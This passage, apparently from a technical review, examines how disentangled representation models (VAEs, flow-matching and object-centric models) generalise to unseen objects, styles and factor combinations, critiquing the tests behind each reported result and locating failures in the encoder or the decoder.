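The groups also define what counts as content. Hosoya grouped the Multi-PIE faces by person and outfit, so the content included clothing and hairstyle. He drew each KTH group from a single clip, so the content included the background and the direction of movement. A model can therefore pass a test on unseen clips and still fail to recognise a person in a new place.

Coarse classes cause a different problem. After Gabbay and Hoshen merged their 163 training cars into 50 broader classes, LORD no longer preserved the exact car model when it changed the viewpoint. A single class code can't describe several different cars, and the transformation code isn't supposed to encode their differences. For LORD to work well, the images in a class have to share nearly everything except the transformation.

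This may be easy if the data come from video or from a turntable with a camera, but impractical for a large collection of unrelated photographs.

### Later models and what they actually held out

*CIGMO* (Hosoya, 2022) extended GVAE to datasets that mix several kinds of object. Chairs vary in different ways than cars do, so CIGMO has a separate content encoder and decoder for each category, although these share many layers. Another network estimates the probability that an image belongs to each category and averages the estimates over the group. The training loss weights each category's reconstruction error by this averaged probability. The model receives groups but no category labels, so it has to learn the categories from the data.

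Hosoya tested CIGMO on images rendered from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, with ten kinds of object in 30 views each. The training set had 21,888 objects and the test set 6,210 others, far more than in his earlier experiments. Each group had three images, and the viewpoint code again had three numbers. CIGMO sorted the unseen objects into kinds more accurately than earlier methods, including ML-VAE followed by a standard clustering algorithm, which sorted 54.5% of images correctly when there were ten kinds. Hosoya also reports that the specialised codes improved one-shot identification of individual objects.

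This is a stronger test of new objects than the one with 159 chairs, but all ten kinds of object were in the training set. An object of an eleventh kind would have to be represented with one of the existing categories, so the problem of a class with no place of its own recurs at the level of kinds of object.

Other recent models make claims about "unseen" data that don't involve new classes. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents V3, which learns from samples divided into fragments. For example, a sample might be a handwritten phone number in a single ink colour, with each digit as a fragment. V3's training objective encourages one code to vary within a sample while keeping the same vocabulary across samples, and another to stay constant within a sample but differ between samples. Wu and colleagues call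 the method unsupervised because it uses no labels for digits or colours, but it needs information about which fragments come from the same sample, so the data is grouped.

V3 also reverses Hosoya's terms. It treats the ink colour that a group shares as "style" and the digit that varies within the group as "content". When Wu and colleagues tested V3 on unseen ink colours, they measured how accurately it recognised the digits, which is equivalent to reading the viewpoint of an unseen chair. This test is useful, but it doesn't show whether V3 gave the new colour a sensible code. V3 represents the digits with a fixed list of ten codes, so it has no code for an eleventh symbol.

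Without further training, V3 recognised 57.8% of the digits in new colours, compared with 84.2% for a similar model trained on digit labels. V3's accuracy rose to 91.3% when it was given one example of every digit in every new colour, and to 99.0% with ten examples of each. These results, often called one-shot and ten-shot, are not comparable with Hosoya's because his encoder stayed frozen, whereas V3 continued to train on the new examples, although without labels. After that training the colours were no longer novel, so only the 57.8% measures generalisation. In a similar test on musical notes from unseen instruments, V3 recognised 90.5% of the pitches before any further training, so the size of the initial drop depends heavily on the data.

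*CLEAR* (Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard, 2025) adds the safeguard that GVAE and ML-VAE lack. It trains a VAE with two additional loss terms. One pulls together the content codes of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. The other does the reverse for the transformation codes, penalising similarity between those of images with the same label. This discourages the model from encoding the label in the transformation code, without the second network that DrNet needs.

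CLEAR requires a content label for every training image, and its main tests use familiar digits and types of object in styles they did not have during training. In one further test, the model had to detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals that were not in the training data. The hospital is part of the transformation here, and both possible contents, tumour and normal tissue, were familiar. CLEAR scored 0.832 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. GVAE scored 0.740 and ML-VAE 0.729, with much larger variation between runs. But training on only two contents does little to make a group-based model learn a continuous space of them, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the models would handle new objects.

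### Flow matching and the snapping rate

In *SCFlow*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to merge content and style, then ran it backwards to separate them. They created 510,000 images by rendering 10,000 photographs in 51 artistic styles, such as cubism. Style serves as the transformation here, since it changes while the picture's content stays the same.

SCFlow works on image codes from a frozen CLIP network. Its starting point x₀ joins the code of an image with the desired content to the code of an image with the desired style. Its end point x₁ contains two copies of the code for the image that has both. The model uses flow matching to learn the velocity that carries x₀ to x₁. Along the straight path x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, the correct velocity is x₁ − x₀. To separate the content and style of a new image, SCFlow starts from two copies of the image's code and follows the learned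 velocity backwards to get a code for each.

SCFlow was trained on 70% of the photographs and tested on the other 30%, but all 51 styles appeared in both sets. When Ma and colleagues clustered SCFlow's content codes for 25 photographs, the clusters matched the photographs with a score of 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the original CLIP codes. So SCFlow removed much of the style from unseen content. The photographs were new to SCFlow, but CLIP's training images may have included similar scenes. SCFlow's training data also contained every photograph in every style, which amounts to grouping the images by both content and style.

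Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, found that SCFlow's codes still leaked, particularly on unseen samples. Their successor to SCFlow, CAtFM, adds loss terms that pull together codes with the same content or style label and push the others apart. It is more supervised than SCFlow because it uses both the content and style labels directly.

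They also tested 14 styles that neither model had trained on. For each image in a new style, they searched for the most similar style code among those of the 14 new styles and the 51 familiar ones. The snapping rate is the share of these images that the model assigns to a familiar style. A similar failure appeared in the tests of new values, where models' answers tended to fall within their training range.

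The last column of the table is 100% minus the first two columns, assuming both describe the closest match.

| Model | Matched to the correct new style | Matched to a familiar style (snapping rate) | Matched to the wrong new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.3% | 33.9% | 27.8% |
| SCFlow | 55.9% | 23.1% | 21.0% |
| Multi-similarity loss | 12.1% | 16.4% | 71.4% |
| CAtFM | 65.0% | 16.3% | 18.7% |

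The multi-similarity loss only pulls codes together and pushes them apart, without a flow. Its snapping rate is almost as low as CAtFM's, but it found the correct style for only 12.1% of the images. It separated new styles from familiar ones but hardly distinguished one new style from another. A low snapping rate therefore means little unless the share of correct matches is also high. The snapping rate also depends on the make-up of the collection. If all 65 styles had equal numbers of images, random matching would give a rate of 51/65, or 78%, and adding more familiar styles would raise it further.

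The same measurement would be useful for objects. In Hosoya's few-shot test, the gallery contained only held-out classes, so the model could not mistake an unseen chair for one from its training set. Adding the 650 training chairs to the gallery would show how often that happens. It would also lower chance accuracy to 1 in 809, so the results would not be comparable with those from the original gallery.

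## Moving a trained encoder to new scenes and real images

Most of the tests so far used held-out images from the same dataset as the training images. In practice, people often want to train an encoder on cheap synthetic images and use it on photographs. The appearance, the objects and the camera may all change at once, and the new images may vary in ways the training images didn't, such as in background clutter. If accuracy drops, it's hard to tell which change caused it, but the tester can at least choose which parts of the model to retrain.

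### Freezing, fine-tuning and retraining the readout

| What the tester trains on the new images | What high accuracy shows | What low accuracy could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The encoder still gives each factor value nearly the same code | The code lost the information, or holds it in a different form |
| Only the readout | The frozen code contains the factors in a form the readout can use | The code lost the information, or the readout is too weak or has too few labels |
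| The encoder and the readout | The adapted model represents the new images, whether or not its earlier training helped | The network is too small, or fine-tuning was too short |

Fine-tuning an encoder usually needs no labels, because training can continue with the VAE's reconstruction objective. But the images are then no longer new to the encoder, as with V3's new ink colours.

Every row of the table needs baselines to show whether disentanglement helped, because high accuracy could have other causes. The most direct comparison is with an entangled encoder that has the same architecture and training images, and whose code holds as much information about the factors. An encoder with random weights shows how much the readout can achieve without a learned code. If the encoder is fine-tuned, the tester also needs to compare it with a model trained from scratch on the new images. If it builds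 on a large pretrained network, the tester should also train the same readout on that network's own features. Otherwise, the tester may attribute the effect of pretraining to disentanglement.

### A robot finger in simulation and on camera

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, built a dataset for such tests. Its images show a three-jointed robot finger and a cube on a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. Their values allow 2.9 billion combinations, but only about 1.52 billion are possible because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. The simulated dataset contains one million images. The researchers also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot from the same viewpoint and labelled all seven factors.

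The researchers trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images with eight of the twelve cube colours. Half the models learned from single unlabelled images and half from pairs that differed in one factor. The small networks common in this field failed to capture every factor, so the team used a much deeper one. Codes were fully disentangled only with training on pairs, where 29% of models had a DCI above 0.99. The results for highly disentangled codes therefore come from weakly supervised models.

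Next, they froze each encoder, trained readouts on up to 10,000 labelled simulated images, and tested the readouts without retraining. In the easier setting, OOD1 (for "out of distribution"), the test colours were new to the readout but not to the encoder. *DARLA*'s room task was of this kind. In the harder setting, OOD2, the test images were new to both and showed either the four remaining cube colours or the real robot.

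| Test images | New to the encoder? | Did more disentangled codes give lower errors? | Did input noise in training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, colours new to the readout only | No | Yes, clearly with boosted trees, mildly with a neural network | No |
| Simulated, four new colours | Yes | Somewhat, with boosted trees | Yes |
| Photographs of the real robot | Yes | Barely, if at all | Yes |

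The error was averaged over every factor except colour, so the colour tests measured whether an unfamiliar colour makes the other factors harder to predict. Boosted trees probably benefited more from disentanglement because they split the data on one unit at a time, whereas a neural network can combine units to recover a factor. Some of the advantage in the first row therefore comes from disentangled representations being easier for a particular kind of readout to use.

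Input noise mattered more when the images were new to the encoder. Half the models had trained on images with added fine grain and smooth patches of light and dark. With this noise, the average error for the cube's position in the photographs was below 5% of the range on each axis, or about 1.1 cm. Always guessing the middle would give an error of about 25% if the positions were evenly spread. Errors varied widely between factors, so the result for position doesn't apply to the other factors. The researchers designed the patches to resemble the lighting in the real photographs, which gave the models some help with those images, but the noise also improved results on the new simulated colours.

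Among the models trained on pairs, those with a lower reconstruction loss tended to have a higher DCI. A user can therefore choose a disentangled model without factor labels, but choosing one helps mainly when the encoder has already trained on similar images.

### From reading factors to controlling the robot

Much the same team tested whether these results hold when a model has to act. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders and froze them. They then trained 11,520 policies, small networks that choose the finger's movements from the encoder's code and the state of the finger's joints. Some policies learned to reach the cube and others to push it to a target, all in simulation with four cube colours.

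For fully trained reaching policies, the rank correlation between DCI and reward on colours seen in training by the encoder but not the policy was 0.12 or 0.13, depending on whether training penalised large weights in the policy's first layer. The factors were also usually easier to predict from more disentangled codes. To separate the two effects, Träuble and colleagues predicted each reward from encoders with similar readout accuracy and correlated DCI with the residuals. The correlations fell to 0.01 and −0.09. On colours new to both the encoder and the policy, DCI was unrelated to reward even before this adjustment.

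A readout's accuracy in predicting the factors under the same kind of shift was a much better guide to the reward. For colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80 or 0.89, again depending on the penalty. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computing as training a readout, so anyone choosing an encoder can compare many of them on a small labelled set of shifted images before training any policies.

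The policies also worked with a sphere, although every encoder had trained only on cubes. When the sphere had a colour from the policy's training, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. When the colour was new to the encoder too, almost 70% of the policies did. As in DARLA's reaching task, a policy could succeed without a sensible code for the unfamiliar property, here the shape.

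On the real robot, many of the 960 policies tested reached a red cube without further training. The team then picked 50 policies whose encoders had given accurate readouts on labelled real photographs, and tried them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube, though a policy not selected this way would probably do worse. Selected pushing policies also moved a real cube to its target in recorded trials.

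### From synthetic shapes to photographs of objects

The robot's simulation closely resembled the real scene, with the same factors and viewpoint. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, tested transfer between less similar datasets, such as from coloured versions of the dSprites shapes to photographs of household objects. They trained 20 encoders on each source dataset, using pairs of images that differed in one factor. They then trained new readouts on 10,000 labelled images from the target dataset, first with the encoder frozen and then after fine-tuning it on unlabelled target images.

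They also proposed a disentanglement score, OMES (overlap multiple encoding score), which needs no readout. It uses pairs of images that differ only in one factor, j. For each unit h, the tester correlates its values for the first image of each pair with its values for the second. If the unit ignores factor j, the two values are always the same and the correlation is 1. If it follows only factor j, and the two images' values of j are unrelated, the correlation is near 0. The strength of the link between unit and factor is therefore

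S_hj = 1 − |correlation|

In a perfect code, each row and each column of the table S has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For each factor, the overlap score OS compares the rows with this ideal, which penalises units that follow several factors. The multiple encoding score MES does the same for the factor's column, which penalises factors spread over several units. Each comparison equals 1 minus the average absolute difference, and the tester keeps either the best value over the units or the average. With n factors, the final score is

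OMES = (1/n) Σ_j [ α · OS_j + (1 − α) · MES_j ]

where α is usually 0.5. Suppose that unit 1 has a link of 1 with size and 0.4 with position, and unit 2 has 0 with size and 0.6 with position. Keeping the best values, OS is 0.8 for both factors, because each unit's row is off by an average of 0.2. MES is 1 for size and 0.6 for position, which is spread over both units. OMES is then the average of 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.8.

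The score shows which factor causes a problem and which unit represents it best. But like DCI's disentanglement score, it can be high even when no unit represents a factor. That factor's column is all zeros, which differs from the ideal column in only one entry, so with ten units its MES is still 0.9.

The next table gives results for encoders trained on Color-dSprites, with boosted trees as readouts. Coil contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, and the researchers also rotated and resized these photographs digitally. RGB-D Objects contains video frames of 51 household objects against cluttered backgrounds. The column for one unit shows the accuracy of a readout that receives only the unit that OMES linked most strongly to the factor.

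| Dataset and factor | Guessing | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder | Frozen encoder, one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coil: object | 1% | 23.3% | 44.2% | 13.4% |
| Coil: rotation in the image | 6% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 11.5% |
| Coil: size | 11% | 38.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Coil: viewing angle | 1% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| RGB-D Objects: object | 2% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 36.7% |
| RGB-D Objects: camera height | 25% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 48.6% |
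| RGB-D Objects: viewing angle | under 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Size transferred best to Coil, where a single unit predicted it almost as well as the whole code. Rotation in the image was still readable but had spread over several units. Viewing angle was lost, which is unsurprising because flat shapes never turn in depth, but training on 3D Shapes, where the viewpoint does change, didn't help. Training on photographs gave no advantage in identifying RGB-D objects either. Encoders trained on Coil identified 83.5% of them, slightly fewer than encoders trained on coloured shapes.

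The 86.4% accuracy for objects came from a readout trained on labelled images of all 51 objects. The frames come from videos of rotating objects, so unless the split kept whole videos apart, many test frames would closely resemble training frames. The codes were also far from disentangled on the photographs, with a DCI of 0.10 on Coil and 0.08 on RGB-D Objects before fine-tuning. Dapueto and colleagues did not compare these codes with those of entangled encoders trained on the same shapes. The results show that a frozen encoder can extract useful information from photographs, but not that disentanglement was the reason.

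In one comparison between synthetic datasets, transfer depended heavily on the images' appearance. With an encoder trained on plain dSprites, a new readout predicted each position coordinate with about 76% accuracy when the same shapes were in colour, but about 17% when they were on a noisy background, although no factor had been added. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the noisy images to about 45%.

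Dapueto and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning almost always helps and never does harm, but their results support the first claim better than the second. On the coloured shapes, fine-tuning raised accuracy for colour from 31% to 66% but lowered it for horizontal position from 76% to 71%. On the photographs, it improved accuracy more than disentanglement, and on RGB-D Objects the DCI score fell from 0.08 to 0.06.

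### Microscope images and the pretrained baseline

Much of the recent work still treats real images as secondary. For example, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) computes its disentanglement scores on Cars3D, 3D Shapes and a synthetic version of MPI3D, and adds CelebA for real faces. *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop set up to move the field beyond synthetic benchmarks.

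In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025), Dapueto's group trained encoders on textured dSprites shapes and transferred them to photographs of plankton, yeast and human cells. The encoders took 768 features as input, rather than pixels, and compressed them into a code of ten numbers. The features came from a frozen DINO network trained on ImageNet without labels. The table gives the accuracy of a neural network trained to classify the images. In the last column, this classifier received the DINO features directly.

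| Dataset | Code from pixels, fine-tuned | Code from DINO features, frozen | Code from DINO features, fine-tuned | DINO features alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton, 10 classes | 75.5% | 77.5% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Plankton, 15 classes | 49.3% | 52.0% | 63.2% | 97.2% |
| Yeast, 4 classes | 62.8% | 85.1% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Human cells, 5 classes | 55.7% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 95.0% |

The last column shows that the pretrained features alone were more accurate than the disentangled code in every case, so the rise from 75.5% to 94.6% doesn't show that disentanglement improved accuracy. The researchers present the lost accuracy as a trade-off for a code that people can interpret. Some of the loss may come from compressing 768 numbers into ten, and a comparison with an entangled code of the same length would have shown how much.

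The microscope images have no factor labels, so the group measured disentanglement by passing the synthetic shapes through the fine-tuned encoders. MIG fell from 0.40 to between 0.31 and 0.38 for encoders that used DINO features, and from 0.42 to between 0.12 and 0.32 for those that used pixels. Fine-tuning on DINO features therefore did little damage to the separation of the synthetic shapes' factors, but this doesn't establish how well the code separates factors in the microscope images. Some direct evidence comes from the ten-class plankton set, where the unit for size had a correlation of −0.91 with the organism's measured area. The match was weaker for colour (−0.72) and weaker still for shape.

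They also tested one new class by leaving a kind of plankton called *Arcella* out of fine-tuning and classifier training. The classifier confidently labelled it *Euplotes*. In the code, the two were close in colour and size but far apart in shape and texture, so a user could see how *Arcella* differed from its assigned class. This is a single example, and the researchers don't report how often such a check would catch a new class.

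### One code for each object

All these encoders produce one code for the whole image. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi's doctoral thesis, combines the two robot studies with a third on object-centric models, which divide a scene into objects and give each its own code. If the codes are truly separate, an unfamiliar object should degrade only its own code.

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested four object-centric models and two kinds of VAE on five synthetic datasets, training 250 models in all. In some test images, they gave one object a new colour, a new shape or the texture of a Japanese woodblock print. In others, they changed the whole scene by covering part of it with a grey square, cropping and enlarging it, or including more objects than any training image had.

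They measured how well the models divided the pixels among the objects and how well readouts predicted each object's properties from its code. To find the source of a failure, they first used readouts trained on ordinary images, then trained new ones on the altered images, keeping the encoder frozen both times.

When a scene contained one unfamiliar object, the models generally still separated the objects, although a new texture made separation moderately worse in some cases. Readouts predicted the familiar objects' properties almost as well as before, but often did much worse on the unfamiliar object. Retraining the readouts did not help significantly, so the new object's code had apparently lost information or held it in a form they could not use. The result supports the idea that object codes keep most of the errors confined to the unfamiliar object, but it does not show that they represent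 that object correctly.

Changes to the whole scene had less predictable effects. Adding a grey square or extra objects usually had little effect on how the models separated the objects, but cropping often had a large effect. Readout accuracy generally fell, and retraining recovered only a little of the loss. Good object separation is therefore not enough to show that the codes remain useful. This limits what we can conclude from *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024), which tests transfer on eight datasets with 25,323 images, including real-world scenes, but scores only how well the models outline the objects.

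The 2022 study can't show that object codes are more robust than ordinary ones. The VAEs often did little better than a readout that ignores the image and always gives the same answer, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Dittadi and colleagues called for a fairer comparison.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tests generalisation to new combinations of object properties. It compares the features of two large pretrained networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, with representations from object-centric models built on the same networks. Both kinds of representation are the same size, and the models that use them to answer questions about the images have the same capacity and computing budget. The object-centric representations generalised better when the amount of data, its variety or the computing budget was limited. The original networks' features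 matched or beat them only on easier tests, with plenty of varied data and a larger question-answering model.

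## Finding whether the encoder or the decoder fails

Many of the failures described so far were noticed in the images the model produced. For example, a VAE trained without squares on the right side of the image may reconstruct a square there as an ellipse. The encoder may have given the square the code of an ellipse, which the decoder then drew correctly, or the encoder may have produced the right code and the decoder couldn't draw it. For someone who only needs the code, say to control a robot, the failure matters only if it is in the encoder.

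### Three checks on a failed model

The checks below go from the cheapest to the most demanding. Each one asks where the codes of held-out images land.

| Check | If the codes land in the right place | If they land in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the failed model's codes | The decoder is at fault | The encoder is at fault, and the decoder may be too |
| Train the same encoder network on the true factor values, with no decoder | The network can handle new combinations, so the original training misled it | The network fails even with labels |
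| Freeze a decoder trained on all the data, then train a new encoder on the partial data | The original decoder, or training the two halves together, caused the trouble | The encoder fails even when the decoder can draw every combination |

To inspect the codes, the tester finds the unit that best predicts each factor, using a different unit for each, and plots the two units for the factors in the held-out combination. In a disentangled code, the training images form a lattice with one cluster for each pair of factor values, and the held-out images should fill the gap left by the missing pair. In the grid with one cell missing, the heart at position 4 should land near (3, 4), not with the square at (1, 4).

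Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, recommend plots of this kind over a single score. They found that MIG penalises rotated codes but not folds along the axes, where distant factor values share a code. If the code is rotated, the tester can look for a slanted lattice in the plot or use a frozen readout.

A misplaced code shows that the encoder failed, but the decoder might also have failed if it had received the right code. A misplaced code also doesn't explain why the encoder failed, because the encoder and decoder were trained together. The other checks address this by removing the decoder or by supplying a good one that stays frozen. The frozen decoder requires images of every combination, so that check is possible only in an experiment where the tester chose which combinations to hold out.

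Another check works without those extra images. It searches for the code from which the decoder best redraws the held-out image x:

z* = argmin_z ‖ x − f(z) ‖²

One test starts from the encoder's output and searches for a code from which the decoder reproduces the image. If the search finds one, and a frozen readout recovers the right factors from it, then the decoder can generate the combination and the encoder failed to infer it. The readout is needed because a flexible decoder might produce the right image from the wrong code. When Brady and colleagues ran this search on photorealistic images of animals with unfamiliar textures, readout accuracy clearly improved for every encoder they tested, so part of the error had come from the encoders.

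### A task that forces the factors apart

All this is easier if the code is cleanly disentangled to begin with, which unsupervised VAEs rarely manage. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, solved the problem by giving up on purely unsupervised training. They used the composition task from the group's 2021 study, in which an instruction names the one factor that the model must copy from a second image into the first. The encoder codes both images, and the model mixes the codes unit by unit:

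z_out = z_og ⊙ (1 − c) + z_trans ⊙ c

z_og is the code of the original image, z_trans is the code of the image that supplies the new factor, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The list c has one number between 0 and 1 for each unit. Where c is 0, the unit keeps its original value, and where it is 1, the unit takes the value from the second image.

Suppose the code has one unit for shape and one for position. The original image is a heart at position 2, coded (3, 2), and the other image is a square at position 4, coded (1, 4). The instruction "shape" gives c = (1, 0), so the mixed code takes its shape from the other image and its position from the original. The result is (1, 2), a square at position 2. If the shape unit also carried some information about position, the swap would copy that information too, and the output would be wrong. The model therefore has to encode the factors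 separately to do the task.

Montero and colleagues set c in two ways. In the fixed version, c is the instruction itself, with zeros added to match the ten units, which ties each factor to a unit chosen in advance. In the learned version, the model computes c from both codes and the instruction:

c = σ( W[z_og; z_trans; q] + b )

where q is the instruction, W and b are learned, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The fixed version worked better on dSprites and the learned one on 3D Shapes. Mixing the codes with an ordinary linear layer or a small network disentangled them poorly in preliminary tests.

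The model also had to reproduce its input images, so its encoder and decoder could be used as an ordinary autoencoder at test time. Besides VAEs, Montero and colleagues trained Wasserstein autoencoders, in which only the codes of all images taken together have to match the prior, not each image's bell curve. This constrains the code less, and on MPI3D only the Wasserstein autoencoders learned the task.

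Both the instructions and the target images depend on knowing the factors, so the results don't show what unsupervised training achieves. A failure is more informative, however, because these models had more help separating the factors than unsupervised models do.

### Where the unseen squares landed

As in 2021, Montero and colleagues excluded squares on the right from dSprites and oblongs in the upper hues from 3D Shapes. They also dropped every second colour from 3D Shapes to make the clusters easier to see. For MPI3D, they held out cylinders in half the range of one of the robot arm's axes and kept the other axis fixed. They also removed cones and hexagonal objects because these look too much like pyramids and cylinders for anyone to judge the reconstructions.

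As in 2021, the reconstructions had the right position or colour but the wrong shape. On MPI3D, for example, they often showed a pyramid instead of the cylinder.

Plots of the codes showed that the encoder was already making errors. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the codes of the training images formed neat lattices, but those of the held-out images were more spread out and had shifted onto clusters of familiar combinations. On MPI3D, the shift was milder and grew with distance from the trained range. The plots show typical examples of the most disentangled models, usually with DCI above 0.95, so poor separation of the training data can't explain the errors.

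Removing squares from half the image also makes squares rarer in training, which might bias a model against them. Montero and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with every shape equally common. The models learned disentangled codes more reliably, but they still mapped the held-out images to the wrong place in the latent space.

### Taking the decoder out of the experiment

For the second check, the same encoder networks were trained without a decoder to output the true factor values, with mean squared error as the loss. Each output stood for one factor, so the representation was disentangled by design. On all three datasets, the outputs for held-out combinations again spread out and shifted towards combinations from the training set.

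The squared error slightly complicates this result. If shapes 1 and 3 are equally likely, a network that treats shape as a number minimises its expected error by predicting 2. A tester should therefore also train a classifier for any factor without a natural order. Classification results support the same conclusion, however. *Data Distributional Properties* (del Rio, 2025) reports a model that identified shape with 99.6% accuracy on familiar kinds of data and 0.6% on unfamiliar ones. Colour accuracy fell from 94.1% to 50.5%, while size and material stayed at 91.2% and 87.8%. Random guessing would have scored higher than 0.6% on shape, so the model must have been systematically mistaking one shape for another. del Rio attributes this to the model having learned particular pairings of shape and colour as single features.

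For the third check, Montero and colleagues trained a composition model on all of dSprites, including squares on the right, and confirmed that its code was disentangled. They then moved its decoder into a new VAE, froze the decoder's weights, and trained only the new encoder to reconstruct images from a set that excluded squares on the right. The decoder had already learned to draw the missing squares, so the encoder only needed to find their codes, but in most cases it failed to do so.

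This is strong evidence that the encoder fails by itself on squares in dSprites, the only dataset on which the group describes the frozen-decoder test. But the encoder and decoder can both fail in the same model, since a decoder given the true factors also failed in the 2021 study.

### A decoder that knows where each pixel is

In an ordinary VAE, the decoder builds an image by enlarging a small array step by step, with filters that apply the same operation everywhere. The filters receive no direct information about their position in the image, so the network needs a complicated calculation to place an object at a particular point.

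The spatial broadcast decoder of Watters and colleagues makes it easier to draw an object at a given position. It copies the whole code to every pixel position and appends that pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. With a ten-unit code and a 64 by 64 image, this gives a 64 by 64 array with 12 numbers at each position. A few convolutional layers then turn the array into the image without changing its size. To place the object, the network has to do little more than compare each pixel's coordinates with the position in the code.

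On coloured dSprites, the new decoder raised a VAE's MIG from 0.052 to 0.147. When Watters and colleagues randomly shuffled the coordinates among the pixels and kept the same shuffle throughout training, MIG fell to 0.104. The decoder evidently benefits from the order of the coordinates as well as from having a unique label for each pixel.

Another experiment used circles that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The training set left out a quarter of the position combinations, either in the middle of the image or in a corner. When the middle was missing, the new decoder led to codes for the unseen circles that continued the lattice almost perfectly, while an ordinary decoder led to a badly tangled code. The missing corner was harder, but the new decoder still helped.

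Montero and colleagues repeated these tests with the composition task, then added a second shape. Their new dataset, Simple, contained triangles and squares, and they held out triangles in the middle or in the corner. (In the main text, the shape held out in the middle is the square, but in the appendix and the results it is the triangle.) The errors below are VAE reconstruction losses.

| Held-out images | Error on training images | Error on held-out images |
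|---|---|---|
| Circles in the middle | 115.9 | 157.8 |
| Circles in the corner | 114.0 | 4,313.2 |
| Triangles in the middle, squares allowed there | 129.8 | 267.7 |
| Triangles in the corner, squares allowed there | 129.5 | 523.6 |

Generalisation succeeded only for the circles in the middle. The model trained on two shapes misplaced the codes of the unseen triangles and drew them badly. It had lower errors in the corner than the model trained on circles, which had never seen anything there. This does not show that the second shape helped, because a model that has seen squares in the corner can at least draw something there, and a square covers many of the same pixels as a triangle.

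Adding a second shape also changes which images the encoder can confuse with a new one. When every image shows a circle, a new circle in the middle most resembles circles slightly to one side, and blending their codes gives the right answer. When the images show triangles and squares, a new triangle in the middle also resembles a square in the middle, and blending in the square's code gives the wrong shape.

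### Factors that share pixels

Nearly all the failures described so far involve shape, which led Montero and colleagues to ask how factors combine to make an image. In 3D Shapes, the floor hue sets the colour of the floor pixels and the wall hue sets the colour of the wall pixels. These factors don't interact, because no pixel depends on both. An encoder can read one hue from the bottom of the image and the other from the top, whether or not that combination appeared in training.

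Shape and position interact, because whether a pixel is white depends on both. A white pixel near the corner of a square may turn black if an ellipse replaces the square, or if the square moves slightly to the left. The encoder therefore has to learn how a shape looks wherever it appears, since it can't read shape from one set of pixels and position from another.

Brady and colleagues state the non-interacting case exactly. For every pixel i and any two separate parts of the code, z_k and z_l,

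|∂x_i/∂z_k| · |∂x_i/∂z_l| = 0

so at most one part of the code can affect each pixel.

Montero and colleagues predicted that their models would succeed when the factors in the missing combination don't interact. They held out warm floors with cold walls in 3D Shapes, and cylinders and spheres against a salmon background in MPI3D. The next table compares these results with the earlier failures. All rows are for Wasserstein autoencoders, and the errors are squared pixel differences, which aren't comparable between datasets. The models use the fixed version of c for dSprites and MPI3D and the learned version for 3D Shapes.

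| Held-out combination | Do the factors interact? | Error on training images | Error on held-out images | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: square on the right | Yes | 2.04 | 45.11 | 0.98 |
| 3D Shapes: oblong in the upper hues | Yes | 5.91 | 214.40 | 1.00 |
| MPI3D: cylinder in half of one axis | Yes | 1.59 | 5.23 | 0.98 |
| 3D Shapes: warm floor with cold wall | No | 5.08 | 6.36 | 0.97 |
| MPI3D: cylinder or sphere on salmon | No | 1.69 | 2.52 | 0.97 |

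In 3D Shapes, the error rose 36-fold for the oblongs but only by a quarter for the floors and walls. The codes for the new floors and walls were also where they should be. The contrast was less clear in other models. With the fixed version of c, the error for the floors and walls rose from 5.93 to 32.91, and in MPI3D the error only tripled even in the interacting case. The prediction held, but the size of the effect varied a lot with the data and the model.

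Whether factors interact also depends on the scene. In MPI3D, the object can move in front of the coloured background strip, where its shape determines which background pixels are visible. Montero and colleagues fixed one axis of the arm partly to avoid this. A tester can check whether two factors interact by changing each one separately and seeing which pixels change, but can't tell from the factors' names.

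### Two models built for other kinds of structure

Shape also differs from floor hue in that it comes in separate categories with no values in between. An ordinary VAE has to place these categories along a continuous unit, which might cause the errors. CascadeVAE, from 2019, has discrete units for categories as well as continuous ones, so Montero and colleagues tested it on the missing squares in dSprites. It reconstructed the training images well but often turned the unseen squares into hearts or other shapes. It gave the squares three different values on the unit that should have encoded shape.

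This is a limited test of discreteness because the model's code wasn't well disentangled and gave a single shape several values, even among the training images. The result shows that adding discrete units wasn't enough, but it doesn't show how a clean discrete code would behave.

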